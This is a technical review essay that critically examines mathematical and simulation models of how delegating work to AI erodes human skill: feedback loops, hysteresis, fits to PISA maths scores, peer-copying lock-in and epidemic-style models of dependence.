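One remedy Huang and Vishnoi examine is for a teacher to mark AI-written work more harshly when they detect it, making the penalty the distance from perfect work instead of the square of that distance. For an AI with skill 0.8, the penalty for detected work is 0.2 instead of 0.04. If the teacher detects half of it, the AI is only as attractive as an undetected AI with skill 0.65, and students stop using it sooner. This makes sense in a classroom, where the essay matters less than what the student learns by writing it, but an employer who did the same would be discouraging good work.

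A second remedy is to react more strongly when the AI does worse than the person than when it does better. This mainly helps people who already outperform the AI. Delaying access to AI helps beginners more, because they have enough skill to safely delegate more by the time they start using it.

To test the model, researchers would give people many comparable tasks in each period and record how much they delegate, how well they do alone and how well the AI does alone. Huang and Vishnoi point out that people who choose which tasks to do themselves may keep the easy ones and look more skilled than they are. Researchers can avoid this by withholding AI on randomly chosen tasks.

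They make three predictions. People above the estimated dividing curve should delegate more and lose skill, while those below it do the opposite. Small changes to early reliance should move some people near the curve across it. A stronger AI should lower the curve. They also describe results that would count against these predictions, such as finding that early reliance made no difference to later skill among people who started out equally skilled.

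The first prediction is the weakest test because motivated people may practise more and delegate less throughout, which would make the two groups diverge even without a feedback loop. Randomly delaying access for some of the people near the curve would be a much more convincing test, because motivation would be similar in both groups. Huang and Vishnoi illustrate the calibration with invented data, so nobody yet knows where the curve lies for any real task.

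### Hysteresis from a steep threshold

Krakauer's *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) also models one person with two equations, but examines what happens as a tool becomes more available. The variables are competence (performance without the tool) and reliance. When availability rises past about 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, the competent state disappears and competence collapses. It returns only when availability falls below about 0.38. Between these values, two people with the same tool can remain in different states, one competent and the other reliant, because the competent one learned the task before using the tool.

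If reliance is held constant and the tool is fully understandable, Krakauer's competence equation leads to the same formula as Huang and Vishnoi's skill equation, with Δ = 1.2. The hysteresis must therefore come from his reliance equation. In that equation, people turn to the tool when their competence drops below a fixed threshold of 0.5, without comparing themselves with the tool. They do so abruptly, with the pull towards the tool more than three times as strong at competence 0.4 as at 0.6.

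Krakauer's equations can have two stable states only if the steepness of the response is above 4, and he sets it to 12. At 4, the pull would be about one and a half times as strong at 0.4 as at 0.6. With a response that gentle, competence would decline smoothly as the tool became more available and recover along the same path. Huang and Vishnoi don't need a steep response, because in their model even a small advantage for the AI keeps increasing delegation for as long as it lasts.

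Krakauer also assumes that a tool limits how competent its user can be. The limit is the tool's transparency, the share of its workings that a user can reconstruct. A map is transparent, while a satnav mostly isn't. If transparency is below a critical value, everyone loses their competence, however well trained they were. But the limit in the equation applies even to work people do themselves, which seems implausible for a taxi driver who learned the city before buying a satnav.

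The evidence is strongest for the individual parts of this model. Krakauer fits his forgetting term to a review of 53 studies and estimates that unused cognitive skills have a half-life of about 48 days, compared with 106 days for physical skills. He rates the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect, and notes that no study has measured all the parts together. The values 0.38 and 0.87 depend on the steepness setting, which he chose without fitting it to data. He proposes raising a tool's availability for a group of people and then lowering it to see whether their competence returns along the same path.

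Both pairs of equations describe one person in isolation. Krakauer adds a separate model of a population, which can get stuck in either near-universal reliance on a tool or near-universal competence. Frigerio and colleagues note that the spread of AI use from person to person can also produce two stable states. Neither Krakauer nor Huang and Vishnoi fit their full pair of equations to observations of skill and delegation. *The enrichment paradox* attempts a closer comparison with data, using a similar two-variable model and school test scores from 15 countries.

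## A model fitted to school test scores

*The enrichment paradox*, which Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han published in March 2026, is the most ambitious attempt so far to fit the delegation loop to data. It reports that human skill collapses when AI capability passes about 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the model accounts for almost 95% of the variation in maths scores across 15 countries. The fit to maths scores does little to support the predicted collapse, because the scores test only one of the model's two equations and the collapse comes from simulations with different settings.

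### The equations

Skill is H, delegation is D and the AI's capability is K, all between 0 and 1. Skill and delegation change at these rates:

- skill: α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD
- delegation: D(1 − D) × [γ(K − H) + δ × average delegation in the population]

The speed of learning is α and that of forgetting is β. People respond to the gap between the AI's skill and their own with strength γ, and copy each other with strength δ. Copying can outweigh the skill gap. In the simulations, where γ and δ are both 0.5, people who are better than the AI by 0.05 still delegate more if average delegation is above 5%.

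The 0.01 lets people with no skill relearn, slowly at first. Ignoring that small term, forgetting outpaces learning at every skill level once βD exceeds α(1 − D). With the simulations' values of 0.05 for α and 0.03 for β, this happens when delegation is above 0.625. A programmer who does a third of her work herself would eventually lose nearly all her skill. In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, with the same ratio of forgetting to learning, her skill would settle at about 0.45. The two models give very different results for this ordinary way of working entirely because they use different assumptions about how people with little skill learn.

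### Simulated collapse, practice and outages

Park, Kim and Han simulated 100 people for 200 time steps, 50 times at each level of AI capability. Everyone started with skill of about 0.8 and delegation of about 0.1, and both varied slightly at random.

| AI capability | Average skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The paper then fixes AI capability at 0.9 and makes people in the model do a share of tasks without AI. Average skill falls from 0.8 to 0.159 without this rule, to 0.305 when the share is 20% and to 0.528 when it is 40%. The paper describes the 20% rule as preserving 92% more skill, which is correct as a ratio, but the rule prevents less than a quarter of the loss.

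Frequent AI outages have a similar effect, because they also force people to practise. When AI was unavailable for a quarter of the time steps, average skill ended at 0.346, against 0.127 with no outages. This is the paper's 2.7-fold gain, though its supplement gives 2.3 for the simulation. The comparison counts only skill, not the quality of the work. If people delegate everything whenever they can, average quality drops from 0.90 to about 0.76, because people with a skill of 0.346 do a quarter of the tasks. Planned practice is better than unreliable AI, since an employer can choose tasks on which mistakes matter less.

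Under the paper's own settings, recovering skill takes no longer than losing it, provided people stop delegating. This contradicts the paper's warning that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. The supplement puts the time to get from no skill to 0.5 without AI at about 2,000 time units, but learning speeds up as skill grows, and solving the equation gives about 92. Falling from 0.5 to 0.01 under full delegation takes about 130.

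### Why the threshold is near 0.85

As in Huang and Vishnoi's model, both extremes are stable for every AI capability below 1, so the equations have no tipping point at 0.85. Park, Kim and Han attribute the simulated threshold to random noise, which pushes some people across the dividing curve even though the skilled state is still stable.

The starting point matters at least as much. The simulated people begin with skill of 0.8, so an AI at 0.7 is worse than they are and an AI at 0.85 is better. If the equations start from the same point with the same settings and no noise, skill recovers fully at an AI capability of 0.7 and collapses at 0.85. (The published equations leave out a "scope" setting for the share of tasks AI can do, which affects the simulations.) If people instead start with skill of 0.95 and delegation of 0.02, they keep their skill at an AI capability of 0.85. In the paper's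 test of five other settings, the threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92, but the test didn't vary starting skill. A profession whose members start out more skilled, or delegate less at first, would have a different threshold.

Near the threshold, the equations also produce a larger loss than the simulation. They treat everyone as having the average skill and average delegation, so everyone collapses together. In the simulation, some people happen to delegate less and keep practising, which keeps the average higher. The paper puts the extra loss in the equations at 46% to 152% and calls the equations a worst case, though this isn't true everywhere. When the average person is well on the safe side of the curve, the equations keep everyone skilled, while noise in the simulation can still push a few people across it.

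### The fit to maths scores

PISA is a test of 15-year-olds that the OECD runs every few years. Park, Kim and Han fitted the model to 102 maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using the share of each country's population on the internet as the measure of its delegation. They estimated three parameters shared by all the countries: 0.013 for α, 0.004 for β, and 787 for the score that corresponds to full skill. An average score of 500 therefore means a skill of 0.64.

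The fit takes delegation from internet statistics, so it doesn't use the second equation. It therefore doesn't test whether people with less skill delegate more, and it doesn't include AI capability. The main simulations don't use the fitted values. Learning is about four times as fast in them as in the fit, and forgetting is more than seven times as fast.

The model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in the 102 scores (R² = 0.946). Most of that variation is between countries. The Hechinger Report's *Math rankings PISA 2022* (2023) lists Indonesia at 366, over 100 points below the OECD average of 472. Most countries' scores change by much less than that over time. If country averages had a standard deviation of 45 points, and each country's scores varied around its own average with a standard deviation of 10, predicting that no country ever changes would give an R² of 45²/(45² + 10²), or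 0.95. In the paper's comparison, a rival model in which each country has its own level and all decline at the same rate has an R² of 0.961 without using internet data.

The paper favours its model because it needs only three settings, against 16 for that rival and 30 for a separate straight line per country. It compares the models by BIC, a measure that penalises each extra setting, where lower is better. The paper's model gets 521, the rival 547 and the straight lines 541. But the skill equation also needs a starting skill for each of the 15 countries, which three shared settings can't supply. The paper doesn't explain where these values came from. If they were estimated from the test scores, they should count as settings too. At a penalty of about 4.6 each, 15 more settings would raise the model's BIC to about 590, the worst of the three.

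The OECD average alone was not enough to identify α. The fit was about equally good for any α between 0.0001 and 0.1, because a single declining series mostly shows forgetting minus learning. For example, at a score of 472 and delegation of 0.9, the fitted values give a fall of about 1.4 points a year, and so does a model with no learning and a β of 0.0034.

Adding countries narrowed the range for α to between 0.008 and 0.038. Where few people are online, the equation includes almost no forgetting, so any gain in scores measures the speed of learning. This inference holds only if scores in countries such as Indonesia, where 2% of people were online in 2003, rose because students were practising without the internet. Scores might equally have risen because those countries built schools or trained teachers.

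### What else changed

Park, Kim and Han acknowledge that the pandemic, curriculum reforms and changes in the student population could also explain falling scores. They reply that the OECD average was already falling before the pandemic, from 500 in 2003 to 489 in 2018. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, which follows the same 23 countries throughout, shows that maths scores stayed close to their 2003 level until 2018 and then fell sharply. Much of the earlier fall in the OECD average probably reflects lower-scoring countries joining the OECD. Internet use spread gradually over those years, which fits poorly with scores that stayed nearly flat for so long and then dropped.

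They also argue that any other cause would have to vary with internet use across 15 countries. This argument has some merit. The OECD (2026) found that between 2015 and 2025, maths scores fell by 22 points in its member countries and by only eight in the other participants. However, scores barely changed in Korea, one of the most connected countries in the world.

Scores can also fall without any loss of skill. In most countries, students reported putting less effort into the 2025 test than students did in 2018 or 2022, and more of them gave fast, wrong answers in reading. The share of fourth-graders who missed school at least once every two weeks also rose, from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023.

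Internet adoption is a weak proxy for delegation. A student can spend all day online without delegating any maths. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* also reports that students who make moderate use of devices for learning at school score higher in science than those who use them very heavily or not at all.

PISA also tests a new group of 15-year-olds each time, so a falling average doesn't mean that anybody forgot anything. The fitted α is also far too low to describe individual students. With that α, a student at today's average would gain about 2.5 points a year even with no delegation, while the OECD estimates that 15-year-olds gain about 20.

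### Two decades of data and a forecast of centuries

The paper gives no time unit for the fitted rates. Years are the only plausible unit, because if the rates were monthly, scores would fall by about 17 points a year. The table starts from the 2022 average and holds delegation at 0.9. For comparison, the last column shows an invented curve that starts with the same slope but levels off at 400.

| Years after 2022 | Fitted equation | Curve levelling off at 400 |
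|---|---|---|
| 0 | 472 | 472 |
| 20 | 444 | 448 |
| 100 | 351 | 410 |
| 300 | 204 | 400 |
| Eventually | 4 | 400 |

After 20 years the two differ by four points, which is less than the model's largest error on the OECD average, 5.1 points in 2018. Two decades of scores therefore aren't enough to tell whether maths skill will decline modestly or fall to almost nothing. An average of 4 would also be hard to interpret, since the PISA scale has no natural zero and the lowest-scoring participant in 2025 averaged about 311.

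Newer data allow a test of the fitted rates over a shorter period. Under full delegation, the equation has no learning and skill falls by 0.4% a year, its maximum rate of decline. Starting from a score of 472, that is less than six points in three years. The OECD average fell by nine points between 2022 and 2025. The OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) reports that it had fallen by 15 points in the previous four years, when the equation's maximum decline was about eight.

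Individual countries fit no better. For a country scoring 500, the equation allows a loss of at most about 20 points a decade, but Finland has been losing 45. Even with no internet use, the equation allows a gain of at most 26 points a decade, but Türkiye has been gaining 35. A learning rate at the top of the paper's range would allow Türkiye's gain but not Finland's loss. Both countries are among the 15 in the fit. Something other than the model's slow forgetting must have moved these scores, so it is hard to say how much of the earlier decline was due to forgetting.

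### Decay rates from single comparisons

Park, Kim and Han also estimate forgetting from four earlier studies: school students who used GPT-4, doctors who used AI in colonoscopies, drivers who used satnavs and pilots who used autopilots. For each, they take one percentage decline and the length of exposure, and calculate

β = −ln(1 − decline) / time

The doctors' detection rate fell by 21% over 12 weeks, for example, so β is 0.236/12, or about 0.02 a week. The formula gives a β that exactly fits any decline, whether 2% or 80%, so the fit is no evidence for the model. The paper acknowledges that such estimates have "zero degrees of freedom". A second measurement of the same doctors some weeks later could have contradicted the predicted curve.

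Some of the declines are also doubtful. The students scored 17% lower than classmates without AI, but they may have learned less rather than forgotten anything. Among the pilots, 38% failed certain tasks, which the paper treats as a 38% loss of skill over a 240-month career. For the drivers, the paper converts a correlation between satnav use and spatial memory into a 30% decline, though a correlation doesn't show how much anyone lost.

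In the paper, the four rates differ by a factor of about 25, but that figure compares a rate per session with a rate per month. On a monthly scale, the doctors' rate is more than 40 times the pilots'. Converting the students' rate to that scale requires an assumption about how often they had sessions.

### GPT-4 and the threshold

To compare real AI systems with the threshold, Park, Kim and Han divided each system's score by a human score on four tests: academic multiple-choice questions, coding problems, the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam. They capped each ratio at 1 and averaged the four. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57 and GPT-4 averaged 0.86, so GPT-4 was just past the threshold in March 2023. GPT-4o reached 0.94 in 2024 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in 2025. Using a lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would reduce its average to 0.83, below the threshold, but would delay the crossing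 by only about a year.

Taken literally, this predicts that people working in these fields will lose most of their skill. It doesn't predict when, because the simulation's time steps have no stated length. If people delegated everything, they would lose half their skill in 35 weeks at the doctors' rate of forgetting, or in 173 years at the rate fitted to school scores. Finding no collapse by 2026 would therefore not be evidence against the model.

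Exam ratios are also weak evidence about delegation. GPT-4 matched the human score on the medical exam in 2023, but answering multiple-choice questions well doesn't enable a system to take over a doctor's physical examinations.

The 2025 PISA results are the first since chatbots became common. In OECD countries, 46% of students now use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. Students who used AI for particular schoolwork tasks, such as drafting or summarising, scored about 20 points lower in science than those who didn't, possibly because struggling students are more likely to ask AI for help with their homework. Students who used AI weekly for general purposes scored about the same as non-users. Average science scores held steady between 2022 and 2025, and the largest fall in maths came before ChatGPT existed.

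A better test would compare tools of different strengths. Researchers could randomly assign teams an older or a newer AI model for a year and regularly test each person without it. If skill declines smoothly with AI capability, each step up in strength should reduce skill by about the same amount. If there is a threshold, people should lose little skill with the weaker models and much more with slightly stronger ones.

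The paper proposes trials that vary access to AI and track skill over time. Until such studies exist, according to the paper, the evidence supports "the model's parameters (decay rates) but not its structural predictions", and the threshold is a hypothesis. Even the decay rates have weak support, given how they were obtained. The paper also has no data for estimating δ, the strength with which people copy each other, although in the simulations copying can lead people to delegate work that they still do better than the AI.

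## Populations in which people copy one another

In *The enrichment paradox*, people copy how much others delegate, regardless of the results. In two similar models from late 2026, copying depends on results. Frigerio and colleagues published one in October, and Lambiotte, working independently, published the other in November. In both, a population can get stuck relying on AI. But the risk is much smaller when the model tracks each person's skill instead of the average, and the chance of getting unstuck depends on how fast people relearn.

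### The shared rules

In these models, each person either works alone or uses AI at any given time. The skill of someone who works alone rises towards 1, and the skill of someone who uses AI falls towards a minimum. Lambiotte sets this minimum at zero, while Frigerio and colleagues let it vary and call it η. A programmer who hands half her tasks to AI every day therefore has to be modelled as switching repeatedly between working alone and using AI.

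Unaided work is worth bₕ times the person's skill. AI-assisted work is worth bₐ − cx, where x is the share of people using AI and c is the strength of crowding, the loss of value as similar outputs accumulate.

From time to time, each person looks at a randomly chosen peer. If the peer uses the other method, the person may copy it, and is slightly more likely to do so if the peer is earning more. At the settings Frigerio and colleagues use for hysteresis, a person has a 55% chance of copying a peer who earns 0.4 more and a 45% chance of copying one who earns 0.4 less. People also occasionally switch at random, which represents curiosity or a tool being temporarily unavailable.

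People learn about AI from each other. In the workplace interviews in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), people commonly discovered tools through casual conversation with colleagues. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) cites a finding that seeing others use AI increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. This is evidence that people copy one another, but not necessarily that they copy based on results.

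Copying a person's method also doesn't transfer their skill. An AI user with a skill of 0.1 who gives up AI to copy a successful expert produces work worth a tenth of the expert's.

### Skill loss against crowding

Suppose that a share x of people use AI and that average skill has settled, at 1 − (1 − η)x. If the people who work alone have average skill, their work is worth bₕ − bₕ(1 − η)x. Subtracting this from the value of AI-assisted work gives

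AI's advantage = bₐ − bₕ + Γx, where Γ = bₕ(1 − η) − c

The first part of Γ is the effect of skill loss, which makes AI more attractive as more people use it. Crowding has the opposite effect. With bₕ = 1, η = 0 and c = 0.25, Γ is 0.75. If the benefit bₐ is 0.6, AI's advantage is −0.4 + 0.75x, which is positive only when more than 53% of people use AI. Adoption therefore rises if it starts above 53% and falls if it starts below. With c = 1.2, Γ is −0.2, and adoption settles at a single level instead.

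Random switching pushes adoption towards one half, which can merge the two stable states. If m is the rate of random switching, adoption stops changing when

x(1 − x)(bₐ − bₕ + Γx) + m(1 − 2x) = 0

Solving this for bₐ gives the benefit at which adoption would stay at a given x. That benefit rises with x wherever m[1/x² + 1/(1 − x)²] is greater than Γ. The bracket is smallest at x = ½, where it equals 8. A given benefit can therefore have two stable levels of adoption only if Γ > 8m, and otherwise has only one. Frigerio and colleagues set m to 0.002, so a Γ of just over 0.016 is enough.

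These settings produce a hysteresis loop, with the upward jump at a benefit of about 0.925 and the downward jump at about 0.325. Without random switching, the jumps would occur at 1 and 0.25. The upward jump lowers the average value of people's work, the model's measure of welfare, from about 0.95 to 0.68, because nearly everyone then bears the full cost of crowding. People don't anticipate this loss because they compare only current results and ignore their own future skill and the effect on everyone else.

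Crowding may not increase linearly with AI use. In their supplement, Frigerio and colleagues find that if crowding becomes serious only when AI use is common, a population can tip from working alone to partial use. If crowding grows early and then levels off, the population can instead tip from partial to nearly complete use. Finding that an occupation has settled at partial use therefore wouldn't rule out a later jump.

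### Why averages overstate lock-in

The derivation above assumed that people who work alone have average skill, but they should have more because they are the ones practising. How much more depends on ρ, the speed at which skills change divided by the speed at which people change habits. In the simulation of 3,000 people with an average skill of about 0.6, nearly everyone stayed close to the average when ρ was small, and the population split when ρ was large.

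Frigerio and colleagues derive a skill gap of (1 − η)ρ/(1 + ρ) between the two groups and a corrected Γ of bₕ(1 − η)/(1 + ρ) − c. The table applies these formulas to a population in which 60% of people use AI and average skill is 0.4.

| ρ | Skill of people working alone | Skill of AI users | Corrected Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

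An AI user who looks for an alternative sees colleagues with a skill of 0.70 or 0.85 rather than 0.40, so working alone remains attractive for longer. In simulations of 4,000 people with ρ at about 1, adoption jumped when the benefit rose to about 0.96 and dropped when it fell to about 0.79. The range with two stable states was therefore 0.17 wide, compared with 0.60 in the averaged equations. This range disappears when ρ reaches about 2.8. The figure of 0.325 thus applies only to people whose habits change much faster than their skills.

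To place real jobs on this scale, Frigerio and colleagues use

ρ = 0.69 × (how long a choice persists) / (half-life of an unpractised skill)

They take a half-life of about 50 days, based on Krakauer's estimate for cognitive skills. ρ is then 0.014 for people who choose afresh every day, 1 for a choice that persists for about 72 days, and 2.8 for one that persists for about 200 days. It isn't obvious which value fits a programmer who decides task by task but has delegated roughly the same share of her work for a year.

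In Rahmandad and Sterman's epidemic models, the averaged model closely tracked the mean of the individual simulations when everyone could meet everyone. Everyone can also meet everyone in the AI models, but people have a skill that depends on their past, and the averages are still wrong.

Rahmandad and Sterman's close fits to clustered or varied populations relied on biased parameter values. Something similar could easily happen here, because in a population with ρ = 1, an averaged model with η set to 0.5 could reproduce the corrected Γ of 0.25. A modeller with data on adoption but not on skill might then conclude that AI users keep half their skill when they eventually lose all of it.

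Persistent habits weaken lock-in, but they also split the population into people with high skill and people with low skill. When half the population uses AI, skills are spread evenly between the minimum and the maximum at a ρ of 0.5. At higher values of ρ, they cluster near the minimum and the maximum. An employer could therefore avoid collective lock-in and still have half the staff unable to do the work.

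### The thresholds for adopting and returning

The formula for ρ implies, oddly, that a skill that fades more slowly makes lock-in stronger. This happens because Frigerio and colleagues use one rate for both forgetting and learning, so a skill that is slow to fade is also slow to come back. Lambiotte separates the two rates. He starts without crowding or random switching, and sets the value of unaided work at full skill to 1.

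A lone AI user in a population of experts earns the benefit b, while everyone else earns 1. Others copy her often enough for AI to spread only if b is greater than 1.

Returning to working alone is harder. Lambiotte considers a "holdout", someone who stops using AI in a population that has lost all its skill. She starts with no skill and improves with practice, but she may go back to AI each time she looks at her peers. Anyone who copies her also starts with no skill. The population returns to working alone if each holdout converts more than one other person, on average, before giving up. Lambiotte proves that this happens exactly when a holdout's skill, averaged over the time she holds out, is greater than b.

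For example, suppose that people reconsider once a week and that learning closes the gap to full skill at a rate of 0.2 a week. If a holdout gives up half the times she reconsiders, she lasts two weeks on average, and her average skill is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or 0.29. The exact threshold is slightly higher, at 0.32, because the least skilled holdouts give up soonest. When Lambiotte placed 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users, their chance of bringing the population back disappeared as the benefit rose from 0.30 to 0.34. Doubling the speed of learning raised the threshold to 0.49.

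The speed of forgetting affects neither threshold, because experts have full skill and new holdouts have none, however long the loss took. It does affect how easily a population tips when both outcomes are possible. At a benefit of 0.6, in populations whose skills have settled, the dividing line between the two outcomes falls from 71% adoption to 48% if people forget four times as fast.

Lambiotte infers that training people who give up AI could make a return possible, but that tools that keep users mentally engaged would only slow forgetting, without changing the thresholds. Frigerio and colleagues are more hopeful about engaging tools. In their model, with ρ = 1 and their usual settings, lock-in becomes impossible if long-term AI users keep about 47% of full skill. They and Lambiotte disagree about whether an engaging tool only delays the loss of skill or stops it partway. Testing heavy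 users repeatedly over several years would show whether their skill levels off.

The holdouts in this example also give up fairly quickly. If everyone reconsidered every five weeks instead of every week, a holdout would last about ten weeks, and the simple formula would give a return threshold of 0.67. People who have decided to relearn something, or whose employer insists on it, may hold out for much longer.

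### Equal averages and opposite outcomes

Lambiotte also simulated populations that all started with 70% adoption and an average skill of 0.6, at a benefit of 0.6. Some abandoned AI and others ended with everyone using it, depending on who had the skill.

If everyone is either an expert or unskilled, two of these populations can have the same average skill, 0.6, and still end up differently. In one, everyone working alone is an expert, as are 43% of the AI users. In the other, only 20% of the people working alone are experts, compared with 77% of the AI users. According to the boundary that Lambiotte fitted to his simulations, the first population returns to working alone and the second ends up relying on AI completely. Most of the second population's experts use AI, so other people can't see how well they would do without it. They see only a small group working alone and mostly doing badly,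 while the experts who use AI lose their skill.

The same skill counts about three times as much towards a return if it belongs to people who work alone. Lambiotte could predict the outcome of 86% of the simulations with 70% adoption from the average starting skill alone, compared with 71% for always guessing the more common outcome. Equations that tracked the average skill of each group separately predicted 88%, and adding the spread of skill among people working alone raised this to 97%. The spread matters because the least skilled of these people switch to AI first, which raises the average skill of those who remain.

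This result depends heavily on people judging unaided work by watching others. An expert who uses AI may know how well she could do the work without it, and the programmer in Huang and Vishnoi's model decides by comparing her own work with the AI's. If most people do that, expertise among AI users should count for more than it does here. Frigerio and colleagues acknowledge that their results could change if people instead compared what they themselves would earn from each method.

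### A temporary price cut

Lambiotte tested how long a temporary advantage must last to have permanent effects. He started 10,000 simulated people at low adoption with a benefit of 0.6, raised the benefit to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and later returned it to 0.6. He ran 20 simulations for each duration and counted a population as locked in if most people were still using AI 400 time units later.

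| Duration of the higher benefit (time units) | Populations locked in |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0% |
| 16 | 30% |
| 17 | 100% |

If people reconsider once a week, 16 time units is a little under four months. The critical duration rises to 21 if forgetting is half as fast and drops to 13 if it is twice as fast, so engaging tools would at least allow some more time.

In these simulations, 2% of reconsiderations were random choices, which kept a few AI users around for others to copy. When only 0.5% were random, the critical duration was about 24 and the transition was less abrupt. A real population is unlikely to have a cut-off as sharp as the table's, because people differ in how fast they learn and whom they copy.

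Lambiotte also raised and lowered the benefit gradually. When the change was very slow, adoption passed one half at a benefit of 0.86 on the way up and 0.45 on the way down. When the change was about 30 times faster, it did so at 1.11 and 0.19. The gap widened mostly because people take time to notice and copy one another. This delay complicates Krakauer's proposal to raise a tool's availability and then lower it. Researchers who did this over a few months might see a gap between the upward and downward paths even without lock-in, so they would need to wait at each step for skill and reliance to settle. Changing the benefit continuously at Lambiotte's slow rate would take about 70 years if people reconsidered weekly.

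### Rewarding skill and varying the output

In the basic versions of both models, AI-assisted work is equally good whoever does it. Lambiotte relaxes this by adding a fraction of the user's skill to the value of assisted work. The range of benefits with two stable states then narrows from 0.24 to 0.14 when the fraction is 0.2, and to 0.05 when it is 0.4. This happens because losing skill now makes assisted work worse as well as unassisted work, so it pushes people towards AI less. This is an argument for tools that let experts achieve more than beginners, though a company selling to beginners may prefer tools that make skill matter less.

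More varied AI output has a less welcome effect. Frigerio and colleagues attribute crowding to the clustering of AI output in a few categories. They measure this clustering, d, as the sum of the squared shares of AI output in each category, minus the sum that an even spread would give. Crowding is c = ωd, where ω is the penalty for resembling a competitor.

Suppose there are ten possible plots for a short story and human writers use them equally often. If an AI uses one plot 44% of the time and the other nine equally often, d is about 0.125. If it uses that plot only 31% of the time, d falls to 0.05. With ω = 2 and ρ = 1, this fall in d lowers the benefit at which people adopt AI only slightly, from 0.96 to 0.95, but lowers the benefit at which they give it up from 0.79 to 0.65. If resemblance does no harm, as might be true of tax returns, people give up AI at a benefit of about 0.56, according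 to the paper's approximation.

Crowding matters much more for the return than for the start of adoption because hardly anyone uses AI when adoption begins, and nearly everyone does when it is about to end. Frigerio and colleagues don't recommend keeping AI output repetitive. Their calculation holds everything else fixed, but more varied output would probably be more valuable in itself.

### Proposed tests

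Neither model has been fitted to data. Lambiotte says so directly, and Frigerio and colleagues use published estimates of forgetting only to suggest plausible values of ρ. If crowding grows evenly and nobody switches at random, both models give the same condition for lock-in under weak copying preferences, c < 1/(1 + ρ) when η is zero. This agreement is a useful check on the mathematics, but it provides little evidence about real workplaces because the models share most of their assumptions.

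Frigerio and colleagues predict that the skill gap between people who work alone and AI users will be wider in occupations where habits last longer, growing as ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ measures how persistent habits are. Where habits last longest, skill should cluster at the top and bottom. Checking this requires long-term records of workers' AI use and tests of what they can do without it.

They also propose a test that needs only one survey. Once skills have settled, the gap between the two groups should equal

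(variance of skill) / [(1 − η)x(1 − x)]

The gap should be 0.2 if half of the people use AI, η is zero and the variance is 0.05. But people differed in skill before AI existed. Those differences add to the variance without necessarily adding to the gap, and if the most able people avoid AI, there will be a gap even if nobody has lost any skill. The survey also can't test the formula and estimate η at the same time.

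Lambiotte predicts that a population's ability to return depends on the skill of non-users and recent adopters, more than on adoption or average skill. He recommends measuring relearning as well as forgetting, because they have different effects. He also predicts that a temporary advantage has lasting effects only if it exceeds a critical duration. An AI company could test this by giving comparable firms free access for periods of randomly chosen length, then charging the normal price and recording how many employees keep using the tool. It would have to randomise whole firms, because colleagues copy one another. It would also have to test employees' unaided skill before and after, since people may also keep a tool simply because they have learned to use it well.

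## Epidemic models of dependence on AI

In the models of Lambiotte and of Frigerio and colleagues, people look at how well a peer is doing before they copy the peer's method. Epidemic models leave out that comparison. A person picks up a habit from somebody who has it and may later lose it. *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* uses such a model to argue that a population could tip into dependence on AI. Wang, in *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance*, describes a similar trap that works through human relationships. Both models show how people could become locked into dependence, but neither is ready to be used for forecasting it. Forecasters using epidemic models had far better data for COVID-19, and they still struggled to predict more than a few weeks ahead.

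### The reproduction number

Suppose that 10 of a company's 1,000 employees depend on AI. Each of them makes 0.2 colleagues dependent per month (the contact rate), and 10% of dependent employees recover each month (the recovery rate). If x is the share of employees who are dependent, its monthly change is

0.2x(1 − x) − 0.1x

The factor 1 − x is there because a colleague who is already dependent can't become dependent again. Dependence lasts ten months on average, so each of the first ten employees passes it on to about two others. That number of others is the reproduction number, which equals the contact rate divided by the recovery rate.

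With a reproduction number of 2, dependence spreads until half the company's employees are dependent. At that point, 50 people become dependent each month and 50 recover. If the contact rate is only 0.05, the reproduction number is 0.5, and the number of dependent employees halves about every 14 months.

Dependence dies out whenever the reproduction number drops below 1, however common it was before, so there is no lock-in here. A model needs some extra feedback to produce lock-in.

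### Solé's three groups

*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus*, by Ricard Solé, Giulio Ruffini and seven colleagues, including Krakauer, divides people into three groups. Uncoupled people make little or no use of AI, coupled people use it regularly but can still reason and check its output without help, and persistently dependent people have lost competence that they would miss if the AI disappeared.

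*Language models could trigger sudden shifts toward persistent cognitive dependence* (2026) describes how people move between the uncoupled, coupled and dependent groups. Uncoupled people become coupled when their peers, their institutions or marketing lead them to start using AI. Coupled people may stop using it, or become dependent as handing over their thinking becomes a habit. Dependent people can regain their autonomy through training, rules that require them to verify AI output, or software that makes them think before it answers.

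The extra feedback is collective reinforcement. Independent thinking is easier to keep up when most people around you practise it, because schools and workplaces then reward it and give people chances to do it. As fewer people think independently, this support weakens and the rest find it harder to continue.

A simplified version with two groups and invented numbers shows how this can trap a population. Let the monthly recovery rate be

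0.1 + 0.9(1 − x)²

The 0.1 is the rate at which people recover without support, and the rest of the recovery rate comes from the help of independent colleagues. When hardly anyone is dependent, the recovery rate is close to 1, so dependence can spread only if the contact rate is above 1. Just above 1, dependence climbs from almost nothing to 89% of the population. Lowering the contact rate to 0.9 or 0.7 doesn't reverse this, because few independent people are left to help. Dependence disappears only when the contact rate falls below 0.6.

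When the contact rate is between 0.6 and 1, the outcome depends on how many people are already dependent. At a contact rate of 0.7, the reproduction number for the first few dependent people is 0.7, so dependence dies out if it starts with only a few people. If more than 41% of people are already dependent, the share grows to 81%.

This equation can have two stable states only if the strength of social support (0.9) exceeds the unsupported recovery rate (0.1). Primary reports a matching condition for the full model, where reinforcement must exceed the natural rate at which people abandon the technology.

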